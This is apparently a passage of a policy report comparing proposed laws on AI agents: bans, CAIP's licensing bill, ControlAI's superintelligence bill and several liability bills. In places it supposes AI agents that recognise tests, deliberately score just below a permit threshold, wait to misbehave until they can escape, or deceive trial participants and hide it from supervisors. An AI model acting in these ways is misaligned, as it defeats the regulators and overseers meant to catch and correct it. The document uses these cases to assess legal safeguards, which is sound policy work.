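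This rule is appealing because anyone can count actions. But it assumes that an agent that has behaved well so far will behave well next time, an inference Cohen rejects. An agent waiting until a particular date to misbehave would pass at 99 steps and at every later step before that date. The limit would also need to cover groups of agents, because 700 agents taking 100 actions each can take 70,000 actions in total.

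*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) relies more on tests. It would require them before release, with standard levels of agency so that regulators could compare companies, and it likens them to crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks. The tests would check whether an agent stays controllable under hostile conditions. The comparison with cars is weak because a car cannot recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is the concern with advanced agents. Banks are a closer match because they prepare for their examiners. Mandatory testing is still sensible for agents that can neither recognise a test nor escape from one, and Cohen's argument does not count against it. A legislature could require tests for agents below the capability threshold and ban the construction of agents above it.

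Cohen openly accepted that the ban would be too broad. He said some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but the ban would stop those too because nobody can yet tell them apart from the dangerous ones. He expected research to narrow the ban but doubted that anyone could draw a very tight boundary, and he did not think governments could wait for one. His argument is more persuasive the more likely a takeover seems. Someone who doubts the assumption about reward will think the ban gives up valuable systems to prevent an imaginary harm. Cohen complained that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without saying which step is wrong. That complaint is fair, but banning a whole class of research takes more justification than the fact that nobody has refuted the argument for it.

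The ban would also achieve little if developers moved abroad. Cohen replied that a government could restrict other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or sign treaties and verify that everyone complied. He favoured export controls where diplomacy looked unlikely to succeed. He and Hutter had argued in 2022 that armies would gain nothing from such agents because a weapon has to be "directable" as well as destructive. They had also hoped that the few groups working on advanced reinforcement learning might agree to pursue something safer. The method is now in general use, so persuasion looks much less promising and a treaty would have to cover many more companies.

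Cohen said on the podcast that going straight to a sufficient law might be politically impossible, and that academics might first need to examine the proposal more carefully. He did not regard California's SB 1047, then awaiting the governor's decision, as a version of the proposal, because the bill dealt with disasters such as major cyberattacks and hardly addressed loss of control. Hadfield and Kolt have since worked on registration for AI agents, a milder measure. The closest thing to a ban in a parliament came from campaigners. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the non-profit ControlAI drafted a bill against artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK.

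## Licensing and prohibition bills written by advocacy groups

Two campaign organisations have written AI bills in more detail than most academics, setting out in full the permit and prohibition clauses that Scherer and the *Science* article only sketched. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington wrote a model statute in 2024 that would require federal permits for dangerous AI systems, and published a successor in 2025. ControlAI wrote the UK bill against superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026.

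### CAIP's four tiers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) first posted its bill on 11 March 2024. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) links the bill to an action plan by the firm Gladstone AI. At the formal launch in April, CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risks (CAIP, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause and quoted the most disputed passages.

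The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. Developers' duties depend on a system's tier:

| Level of concern | Systems covered | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Initially, under 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10²⁴ FLOP, with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability | Register the training plan and test every month |
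| High | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or abilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency must write within 30 months |

The drafters had agents in mind, since the definition of medium concern mentions "fully autonomous artificial agents" as a threat that medium-concern systems might accelerate. A medium-concern system that scores 80% on any listed benchmark counts as high concern, so the developer must stop training and report it.

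The mail-order agent from the discussion of the *Science* proposal was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the threshold. Its developer would have to register and test it, but would need permits only if it scored too high on a benchmark or came close to the frontier. An agent that recognised the monthly test could deliberately score 79% to stay below the permit cutoff. The bill makes it a crime for a person to sabotage a benchmark score, but no one commits that crime if the agent does it on its own initiative.

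### Applying for a permit

A developer of a high-concern system needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and deployment. Each permit is narrow. A deployment permit, for example, covers one version of a system and one group of users.

To get a training permit, the developer must state the most it expects the system to be able to do, why that is safe, and how it expects those abilities to develop. It also needs a plan for halting if the predictions turn out wrong, a maximum compute budget, and protection against the system escaping during training. For deployment, it must provide evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" and a plan to monitor it and shut it down. The agency also considers whether the system could survive or spread by itself. These criteria suit agents much better than those for China's negative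 list, which focus on attack and illegal use.

The agency randomly picks three officials, called "AI Judges" in the bill, to score the application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days and can impose conditions or ask for revisions. A company they turn down can appeal to a board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Since nobody can show that a system is aligned before it exists, a developer would go through at least two rounds, one before training and one before deployment. Two rounds would take up to 120 days if each panel meets its deadline.

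Specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, weather forecasting and economic forecasting, qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Jules Robins, another reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw a loophole because a system trained for a narrow task may acquire broad abilities. To predict supply and demand very well, for instance, it would have to forecast much else about the world. The developer of the mail-order agent could describe it as a tool for economic forecasting.

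The permit rules are least clear about turning a chatbot into an agent, which often takes only a browser and a credit card. The developer needs a new training permit for "additional features" and a new deployment permit for a substantial change to the AI model. Mowshowitz could not tell whether something added outside the AI model counts as a feature. A drafter could settle this by requiring each deployment permit to list the tools and accounts the system may use.

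### Liability, crimes and emergencies

Developers would owe a duty of care and face joint and several strict liability, with possible punitive damages. Neither open-source release nor unforeseeable misalignment would be a defence. This addresses Scherer's worry about unforeseen behaviour, but the bill also makes an exception for "bona fide error". A developer whose agent did something nobody foresaw would argue that its mistake was an honest one. If courts accepted this, most of the strict liability would disappear, so the exception would need a narrow definition.

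A person could go to prison for 10 to 25 years for training a system after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying in an application or defying an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier system without ever applying is only a misdemeanour, which carries a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked that an executive who expects a refusal would be better off not applying.

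The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. The government could then suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier development. It could also take any other action "consistent with this statutory scheme" that the agency's head considers necessary. Mowshowitz said he hated states of emergency but saw no alternative, because without one, a President would have to wait for Congress to pass a law before stopping a dangerous project.

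### The critics and the 2025 version

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. He objected most to the clauses on rulemaking. Congress can normally strike down an agency's rule, and the agency may not reissue one that is "substantially the same". Under CAIP's bill, a rule that changed one material threshold or consequence by 20% would count as different. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the agency could issue a new rule with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10²⁴. It could also make the new rule effective immediately by declaring that delay would be dangerous. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, agreed that the 20% clause should be removed.

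He was also uneasy about the scoring. Panels would consider an applicant's "reputation" and willingness to carry out its plans, so a company could meet every technical condition and still be denied a permit because officials disliked its owner. He also objected that appeals give rejected applicants a second chance, when he thought the worst mistake in this field is to approve a dangerous system. If a panel approves such a system one time in five and the appeal board does the same, the company has a 36% chance of getting it through before going to court. The bill partly addresses this. According to Robins, a second official inside the agency has legal standing to object when its head is not cautious enough, though confidentiality rules could hinder that official.

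Open-weight systems, which anyone can download and alter, would fail most of the deployment criteria because their developers cannot monitor them or shut them down. The bill still forbids rejecting them automatically and calls for weighing their benefits. Mowshowitz thought the bill should state outright that open release of a high-concern system would be illegal.

The 2025 text, the Responsible AI Act, addresses some of these complaints. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the Act exempts narrow AI and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors must confirm a frontier system's safeguards before the agency considers a deployment permit, and the agency can demand more safeguards. The emergency provisions now include compensation for innocent parties.

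The exemption covers very large training runs. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour and performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in that time, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 700 times the old threshold for medium concern. The mail-order agent would cost about $43 million to train, so the Act would not apply to it. A dollar limit also exempts more computation as computing gets cheaper. The exemption does spare small companies the paperwork, and the most dangerous systems may well come from the few developers that can spend $1 billion. But that is less certain once people can build agents on top of AI models that others have paid to train.

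In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP defended the Act as "something like the minimum set of policies" that humanity needs for a reasonable chance of survival. It also offered to let congressional offices split the bill up, soften it, or use it without crediting the group. The 2024 version had no sponsors at release, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and no member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. However, a separate House bill summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) combines independent verifiers with emergency orders.

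### Can the United States license AI at all?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint forbids speech until an official approves it, and American courts are hostile to such restraints because of the First Amendment. The objection holds only if building or releasing an AI model is speech.

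Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s, an academic challenged a rule that he needed a licence to share his encryption program. The trial court held that software could be speech. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, which instructs machines rather than people, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) infer from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They expect courts to allow a licensing scheme in either case, provided that its procedure protects applicants. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrain advanced AI, so this forecast may be optimistic. But they are quite pessimistic about classifying AI research as secret, because courts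 would presume that unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A careful drafter would therefore require licences for chips, training runs and the release of weights, but not for scientific papers.

The Supreme Court set standards for fair procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, a court must review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. CAIP's 60-day limit is a good start, but the bill anticipates that the agency may lack the capacity to meet it. The bill also puts the burden of suing on the company. A drafter could require the agency to defend every refusal before a judge within a fixed time, and give the applicant an immediate hearing if a panel misses its deadline.

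The "reputation" score is a bigger weakness, because courts particularly distrust licences that depend on an official's opinion of the applicant. Publishing fixed conditions and giving a permit to everyone who meets them would solve this. It would also help with due process, since Mark and Scher advise regulators to make clear what a developer is entitled to and from when. But as Mowshowitz points out, developers who only have to satisfy the letter of the rules will look for ways around them, so the rules have to be stricter for everyone.

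Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a larger obstacle to licensing than free speech. Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read a power of great economic or political importance into a vague statute, so Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could license AI. CAIP's bill addresses this by stating that Congress intends to delegate the power. In June 2024, after CAIP had published the bill, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts should no longer defer to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws. Drafters now have more reason to define "frontier AI system" in the statute, or to expressly authorize the agency to define it within stated limits.

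Two other clauses are meant to limit the courts. Under the first, a judge could set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would be safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress cannot make courts enforce an unconstitutional rule, so the clause should exempt constitutional claims. The second calls on courts to amend any unconstitutional provision so that it still reduces risk as far as possible. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause sensible, but American judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes. Writing the fallback into the bill would be safer. For example, the bill could say that if a court strikes down the training permit, developers must instead notify the agency 60 days before training.

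### ControlAI's definition of superintelligence

ControlAI's bill is blunter than a licensing bill because it has no permits. The group drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. If the bill became an Act of Parliament, British courts could not strike it down.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-clause draft published by ControlAI, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The version that Sobel introduced, as quoted by Out-Law News, uses almost the same words.

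This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is and about whether a system plans over a long time horizon, which is the test the *Science* proposal depends on. But it does not require the system to act by itself. A hacking tool that lets a criminal gang evade the police might qualify if the damage was serious enough. Sobel and the group had earlier promoted an amendment that would have given the government an AI "kill switch". It covered only systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Including "autonomously" in the new definition would have kept it closer to the systems it is meant to cover.

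### Precursors, and an agent with a credit card

Since a ban on a finished superintelligence would come too late, the bill also restricts three kinds of precursor. One is resources, which must include compute. Another is "accelerants", which must include automated AI research. The rest are four skills that a system can exercise independently:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
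- obtaining or controlling enough money or credit to acquire services or other resources
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system has a skill "independently" if people are involved only nominally, only carry out the system's instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. This is one of the most useful definitions in any of the drafts, because under it a company could not avoid the law by having an employee click "approve".

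The skill with money is the problem, because an agent that pays a plumber from the landlord's account controls enough money to acquire a service, and the clause sets no minimum amount. Clause 7 makes it a crime to facilitate the development of superintelligence, and counts any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating it. Under a literal reading, the developer of the heating agent could go to prison for life for making the agent better at paying bills. The mail-order agent would be an even clearer case, because its developer trains it to earn revenue.

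A court would probably resist this reading, because a precursor skill must also reasonably indicate proximity to superintelligence, and the Home Secretary could narrow the description by regulations. Clause 13 also weighs against it, since it assumes that developers will go on working and requires them to take precautions, in proportion to the risk, against improving these skills by accident. But a company should not have to rely on a judge's common sense when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The bill needs a minimum level for each skill. For money, that might be a sum large enough to rent a large amount of compute.

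The clause on automated research is easier to apply. It creates an offence of pursuing AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning without a person specifying or approving the objectives and methods before each important stage. A company could comply by having researchers approve every stage, but this would slow the work and might become a formality if the agents ran thousands of experiments.

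### Inspections, penalties and a treaty

Companies that supply large amounts of compute would keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the company watching, and the company could not keep the details of the test. This would stop developers from training a system to pass the test, but the system might still detect that it was being tested.

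Under ControlAI's bill, a Home Secretary who reasonably believed that a system's precursor skills were approaching a dangerous level could order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each renewal would require a statement to Parliament. The bill provides no compensation and no special right of appeal, so a developer would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

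A company that developed or ran a superintelligence could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a start-up without revenue could still be fined, whereas it might escape a fine under the Chinese Model Law. The court would also order the destruction of the weights unless it needed them as evidence. These prohibitions bind the Crown, so the intelligence services could not build such a system either. One penalty clause in the published draft cites the wrong provision. It punishes offences under clause 13(7), which is about reviewing a government assessment, but the offence of ignoring the required precautions is in clause 13(9).

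The bill has no rule on civil liability, so it would not help the shopkeeper. It also exempts activities carried out wholly abroad, so a company could move its training runs to another country. The drafters propose to address this with a treaty. The government "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition with inspection and enforcement, hold at least one ministerial meeting every six months, and report to Parliament each year. It would also have to rehearse its emergency plans twice a year. A court could check whether the meetings had taken place, but could not make other countries agree.

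### Where the ban stands

Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. The government will not support it but is considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind.

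Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their own ban in the United States. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set up reviews, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the British one because it also covers systems that surpass people in most cognitive domains, whether or not they threaten the state, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

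The Commons has scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November 2026. The bill is unlikely to get much further without the government's backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

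## Liability bills: strict liability, product liability and the common law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would let developers release AI agents without a permit but make them pay for the harm those agents cause. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that American tort law cannot yet do this for the worst risks, because nobody could pay compensation after a true catastrophe. He wants strict liability for AI developers, and punitive damages (money on top of compensation, meant to deter) for accidents that could easily have been much worse. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the 80-page article, he acknowledges that these remedies are far more controversial than his account of existing law.

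The closest statutory texts are bills in Rhode Island and New York. They adopt a form of strict liability but leave out the punitive damages.

### What negligence leaves out

Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, told Rhode Island legislators that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done less damage. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer skipped an established safety technique, but probably not whether it should have released the agent at all. Weil thinks the established techniques will not be good enough for powerful future systems, so a developer could use all of them, cause serious harm and owe nothing.

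He expects little more from product liability. It applies only to commercial sellers, and he thinks it would not cover AI that developers give away or provide as a service. Its strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the design, but copies of software are almost always identical. For a design defect, the victim has to show that the product could have been made safer without raising its price or reducing its performance too much, which is much like proving negligence.

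Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a developer takes too few precautions because it keeps the profits from its agent while strangers bear part of the risk. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million injury, and a new safety measure costing $4,000 a year would halve that chance. The measure would reduce expected harm by $5,000 a year, so a developer under strict liability would buy it. Under negligence, the developer would buy it only if a court might find it unreasonable not to, which is unlikely for a measure that nobody else uses yet.

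The trade association TechNet (2026), by contrast, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety, because the developer pays however careful it was. This is wrong for any precaution that prevents accidents, since the developer saves the cost of each accident it avoids. TechNet's stronger objection is that strict liability is normally for inherently dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The comparison is reasonable for companies that train the most capable AI models, because few do so, but it is weak for a small firm that adapts one of those models for booking plumbers.

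### Rhode Island's bill on harm to non-users

Senator Victoria Gu introduced bill S 0358 on 21 February 2025, with nine Democratic sponsors in all, according to LegiScan's *RI S0358* (2025). Representative Lauren Carson had introduced the House version, H 5224, in January. Under the House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), a developer would be strictly liable to someone who was not using its AI model if:

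- the model caused the injury
- the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done the same
- neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it

The developer's liability depends on the quality of the agent's conduct, however careful the developer was. Similarly, an employer pays for an employee's negligence even if it hired him carefully.

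The shopkeeper under the burst pipe is a non-user. She would argue that a human caretaker who turned off the heating on a freezing night would be negligent. If the court agreed and the landlord had no reason to expect the agent to do this, the developer would pay. But if the agent had announced its plan and the landlord had ignored the message, he could have anticipated the conduct, and the developer would owe the shopkeeper nothing under the bill, even if the landlord had no money. The developer might claim that the tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide was a user, because the bill does not define the term and the agent reads her messages.

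The bill covers AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. It would not cover the mail-order agent, whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cover a heating agent built on another company's frontier model, because it counts a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative. The frontier developer would be liable for the heating agent.

Some fine-tuned copies fall under neither definition. A fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative if the fine-tuning cost $1 million or less, and as a new covered model if it cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the mail-order company bought a covered model and trained it further with 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would spend about $8.6 million at the chip prices used earlier. Unless the clause on other software applied, the resulting agent would be neither, and the claim would fail. A drafter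 could close the gap by treating every fine-tuned copy as a derivative unless it is a covered model itself.

Some torts depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive. The bill requires the court to presume that the AI had the state of mind a person would have had when acting the same way. The developer can rebut this presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI has no mental states. TechNet calls the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction". The fiction is fairly modest, because the court only has to compare the agent's behaviour with a person's. It is less clear what evidence would rebut the presumption. Perhaps logs could show that an agent sent the wrong document by mistake.

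The developer has two defences. One is that the AI met the standard of care for people who do the same job. The other is a "capabilities failure", meaning that the AI performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. An agent that forecasts demand badly might qualify. TechNet objects that there is no human standard of care for a general-purpose system. But the bill applies only the standard for the job the system was doing when it caused the injury, so the court can compare a heating agent with a caretaker. The comparison is harder for an agent that does something no person could, such as managing thousands of boilers at once.

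Both defences mostly repeat the rule that the agent's conduct must be wrongful by human standards. But the main rule requires the victim to prove this, while the defences require the developer to disprove it, so the text does not settle who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Weil's role and what became of the bills

Weil supported the bill in his testimony and in the sponsors' press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). He regularly consults with legislators, according to Harvard College (2026). The bill follows his reasoning closely, but neither the testimony nor the press release identifies him as its drafter.

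On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding S 0358 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the bill as dead from 20 June. In June 2025, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York bill copies most of the Rhode Island bill's wording but omits the clauses on fine-tuned models and derivatives and does not mention Weil. The Assembly sent it to the same committee again in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

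Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). This version has no compute threshold and also protects users, so a small business that fine-tunes an AI model could be liable to its own customers without being at fault. PRA Group, a listed company, complained in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) that the bill would cover firms it was probably not meant to target.

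The new version is also weaker in one respect, because its defences are "absolute" and also apply to claims under existing law. If a developer never tested its heating agent in freezing weather, but the agent did what a careful caretaker would have done, the shopkeeper could not sue the developer even for negligence. The defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines. The bill failed, according to *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026).

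### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Since no developer could pay for a catastrophe, Weil would charge for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

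The calculation of punitive damages also has to allow for the chance that no warning accident happens. Suppose an agent has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which makes the expected loss $10 million. If the developer will never pay for the catastrophe itself, it has to pay an average of $10 million through warning accidents. If the chance of a warning accident is one in 1,000, the punitive damages for each one must be $10 billion.

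Weil's example omits this step. His $2 billion figure is correct if the accident was certain to happen, or if 0.2% means one catastrophe for every 500 such accidents. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

The method works only if the developer can pay. If a company with $1 billion faces a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion award, its expected cost is only $1 million, a tenth of the risk it creates. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more liability insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities.

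It also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award rises to $100 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is partly right, but a jury has to estimate the chance of catastrophe to the nearest power of ten to set damages, while a regulator can require an off switch without such a precise estimate.

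The most serious problem is that a company can prevent the warning accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. If it cuts the chance of a warning accident to one in 10,000 but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, its expected punitive damages fall from $10 million to $1 million, unless the court notices and raises the award to $100 billion. In an online discussion of the proposal, Weil conceded that this could happen. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk, which the court would also have to estimate. And the agent that Cohen fears, which behaves well until it can escape, might cause no warning accident. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

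American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to one. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but a state legislature cannot override constitutional due process limits.

### The Future of Life Institute's two bills

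Alex Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for US states on 24 July 2026. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier AI models as "products" and their developers as "manufacturers", even when customers use the model as an online service. Courts have been unsure whether to treat such models as products. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the *Garcia* decision suggests that courts may apply product liability to AI software with design flaws.

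Victims would still have to prove a defect, but the bill lists factors for courts to consider, many of which suit agents. One is whether a person could have understood the AI's actions and stopped them in time. With an AI model that works interactively, this may mean approving each action, while one that works alone needs limits set in advance, monitoring and a way to halt it. A developer would not escape liability by providing a stop button that nobody could realistically use. Courts would also consider whether the developer had tested these controls in realistic conditions, whereas Scherer wanted testing in a closed environment.

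Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records were unfavorable to the developer, which would help the shopkeeper prove her case.

The bill covers more developers than its summary suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes the covered models as trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. In the bill, that number is in square brackets, and a developer can count as a frontier developer either by exceeding it or by developing, maintaining or controlling a frontier AI model. The bill defines a frontier AI model entirely by its abilities: it can work in at least two cognitive domains and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure. The mail-order agent might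 qualify at well below 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would match the summary if developers had to meet both tests, which would require changing one "or" to "and".

The bill also extends liability beyond frontier developers, although its summary says only they will be liable. Distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable if their actions helped cause the harm, and a deployer is anyone who uses the AI model, even for their own purposes. The landlord might have to pay the shopkeeper's whole loss and then recover a share from the developer. However, a contract requiring him to cover the developer's liability would be void.

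The companion bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), imposes strict liability and exempts deployers. It applies only if an AI model kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries can accumulate over a year, so an agent that caused two deaths a week in different hospitals would reach the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims should not have to prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

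That argument applies equally to the shopkeeper, whose loss is far too small for the Act to cover. The Act also begins to apply at the scale of harm where Weil expects liability to stop working. A large company can pay for $1 billion of damage but not for $10 trillion, and the Act doesn't require insurance or provide damages for near misses.

### Ball's mixture of publicity and ordinary tort law

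The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute by policy writer Dean Ball, would rely on existing tort law and require large developers to publish more. Ball argues in the draft that duties of reasonable care suit a fast-changing technology better than licences or fixed rules.

His section on liability has little force. A court hearing a common-law claim "should consider" how the developer distributed the AI model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. A developer will often have this control over an agent it runs on its own servers, but usually not over one whose weights it has released. The section creates no claim, defence or presumption and does not change the burden of proof, so a court could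 consider both factors and still decide as it would have without them.

The material control test is awkward when an agent escapes, because the developer could argue that the escape left it without material control. A court should then ask who had control before the escape, and the draft would be better if it included this rule.

The transparency duties are firmer. A developer that has spent $1 billion on frontier AI research in three years must publish its safety framework, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities and when it will stop training or deployment. The framework must address AI that evades control or that, with little human involvement, does things that would be serious crimes if a person did them. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models. A separate duty requires companies with 25 million monthly users whose products children may use, and developers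 of language models for children, to publish the rules that govern their AI's behaviour, including whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

A developer's published safety rules could help an injured person, because a developer that ignored its own rules looks negligent. That risk also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible in those rules.

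Ball's proposal would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on how developers build, test or release AI in four areas: pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. It would keep general state law, including contract and consumer law, and state rules on how people use AI. Rhode Island's bill would mostly survive, since physical injury and property damage are not among these areas. A developer might still challenge the bill in cases of psychological injury.

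### Harm that nobody foresaw

All of these drafts have to deal with agents that do something nobody planned. Whether the developer could have predicted the event depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. The developer of the heating agent could easily have predicted that an agent told to save gas would sometimes provide too little heat, but not that it would turn off those radiators on that night.

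Ball's draft would leave liability to the common law, under which a developer would usually be liable only for a kind of harm that a reasonable company should have expected. Tsalidis's product liability bill treats a harmful output as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw it, and it bars the defence that the AI acted unexpectedly. But foreseeability still matters when the court decides whether there was a defect, because the bill refers to foreseeable misuse, foreseeable risks and warnings about dangers the developer should have known of. A developer can still argue that nobody could have expected this type of harm.

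Under the 2025 Rhode Island bill, a developer's liability depends on what the user could have anticipated, not on what the developer foresaw. As news of misbehaving agents spreads, users can reasonably anticipate more misbehavior, so the developer becomes liable for less. The 2026 version fixes this by making liability depend on whether the user was negligent, since a person can know that agents sometimes fail and still use one responsibly.

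Both versions also require the AI to be the "proximate" cause of the injury. American courts often refuse to find proximate cause when the harm was unforeseeable, so a defendant could still raise the superseding-cause argument that worried Scherer. A drafter who wants developers to be liable for harm from an agent's unexpected behaviour should specify that such behaviour does not break the chain of causation.

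Industry groups prefer the existing rules. NetChoice (2026) opposed a chatbot bill in Illinois, arguing that the bill's main error was treating AI systems as products and that the state's fraud and negligence laws were enough. Those laws may be enough when a company has been careless, but Weil is concerned with cases where no one was careless.

### Insurance, causation and open weights

TechNet argues that developers could not predict or insure against liability under the 2026 Rhode Island bill. Weil thinks an insurer's refusal is useful, because a developer that cannot persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk should not deploy the system. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new kind of agent has none. They might therefore refuse to cover safe agents as well as dangerous ones, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban. Some states also forbid insurance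 against punitive damages, so Weil's plan would need an exception.

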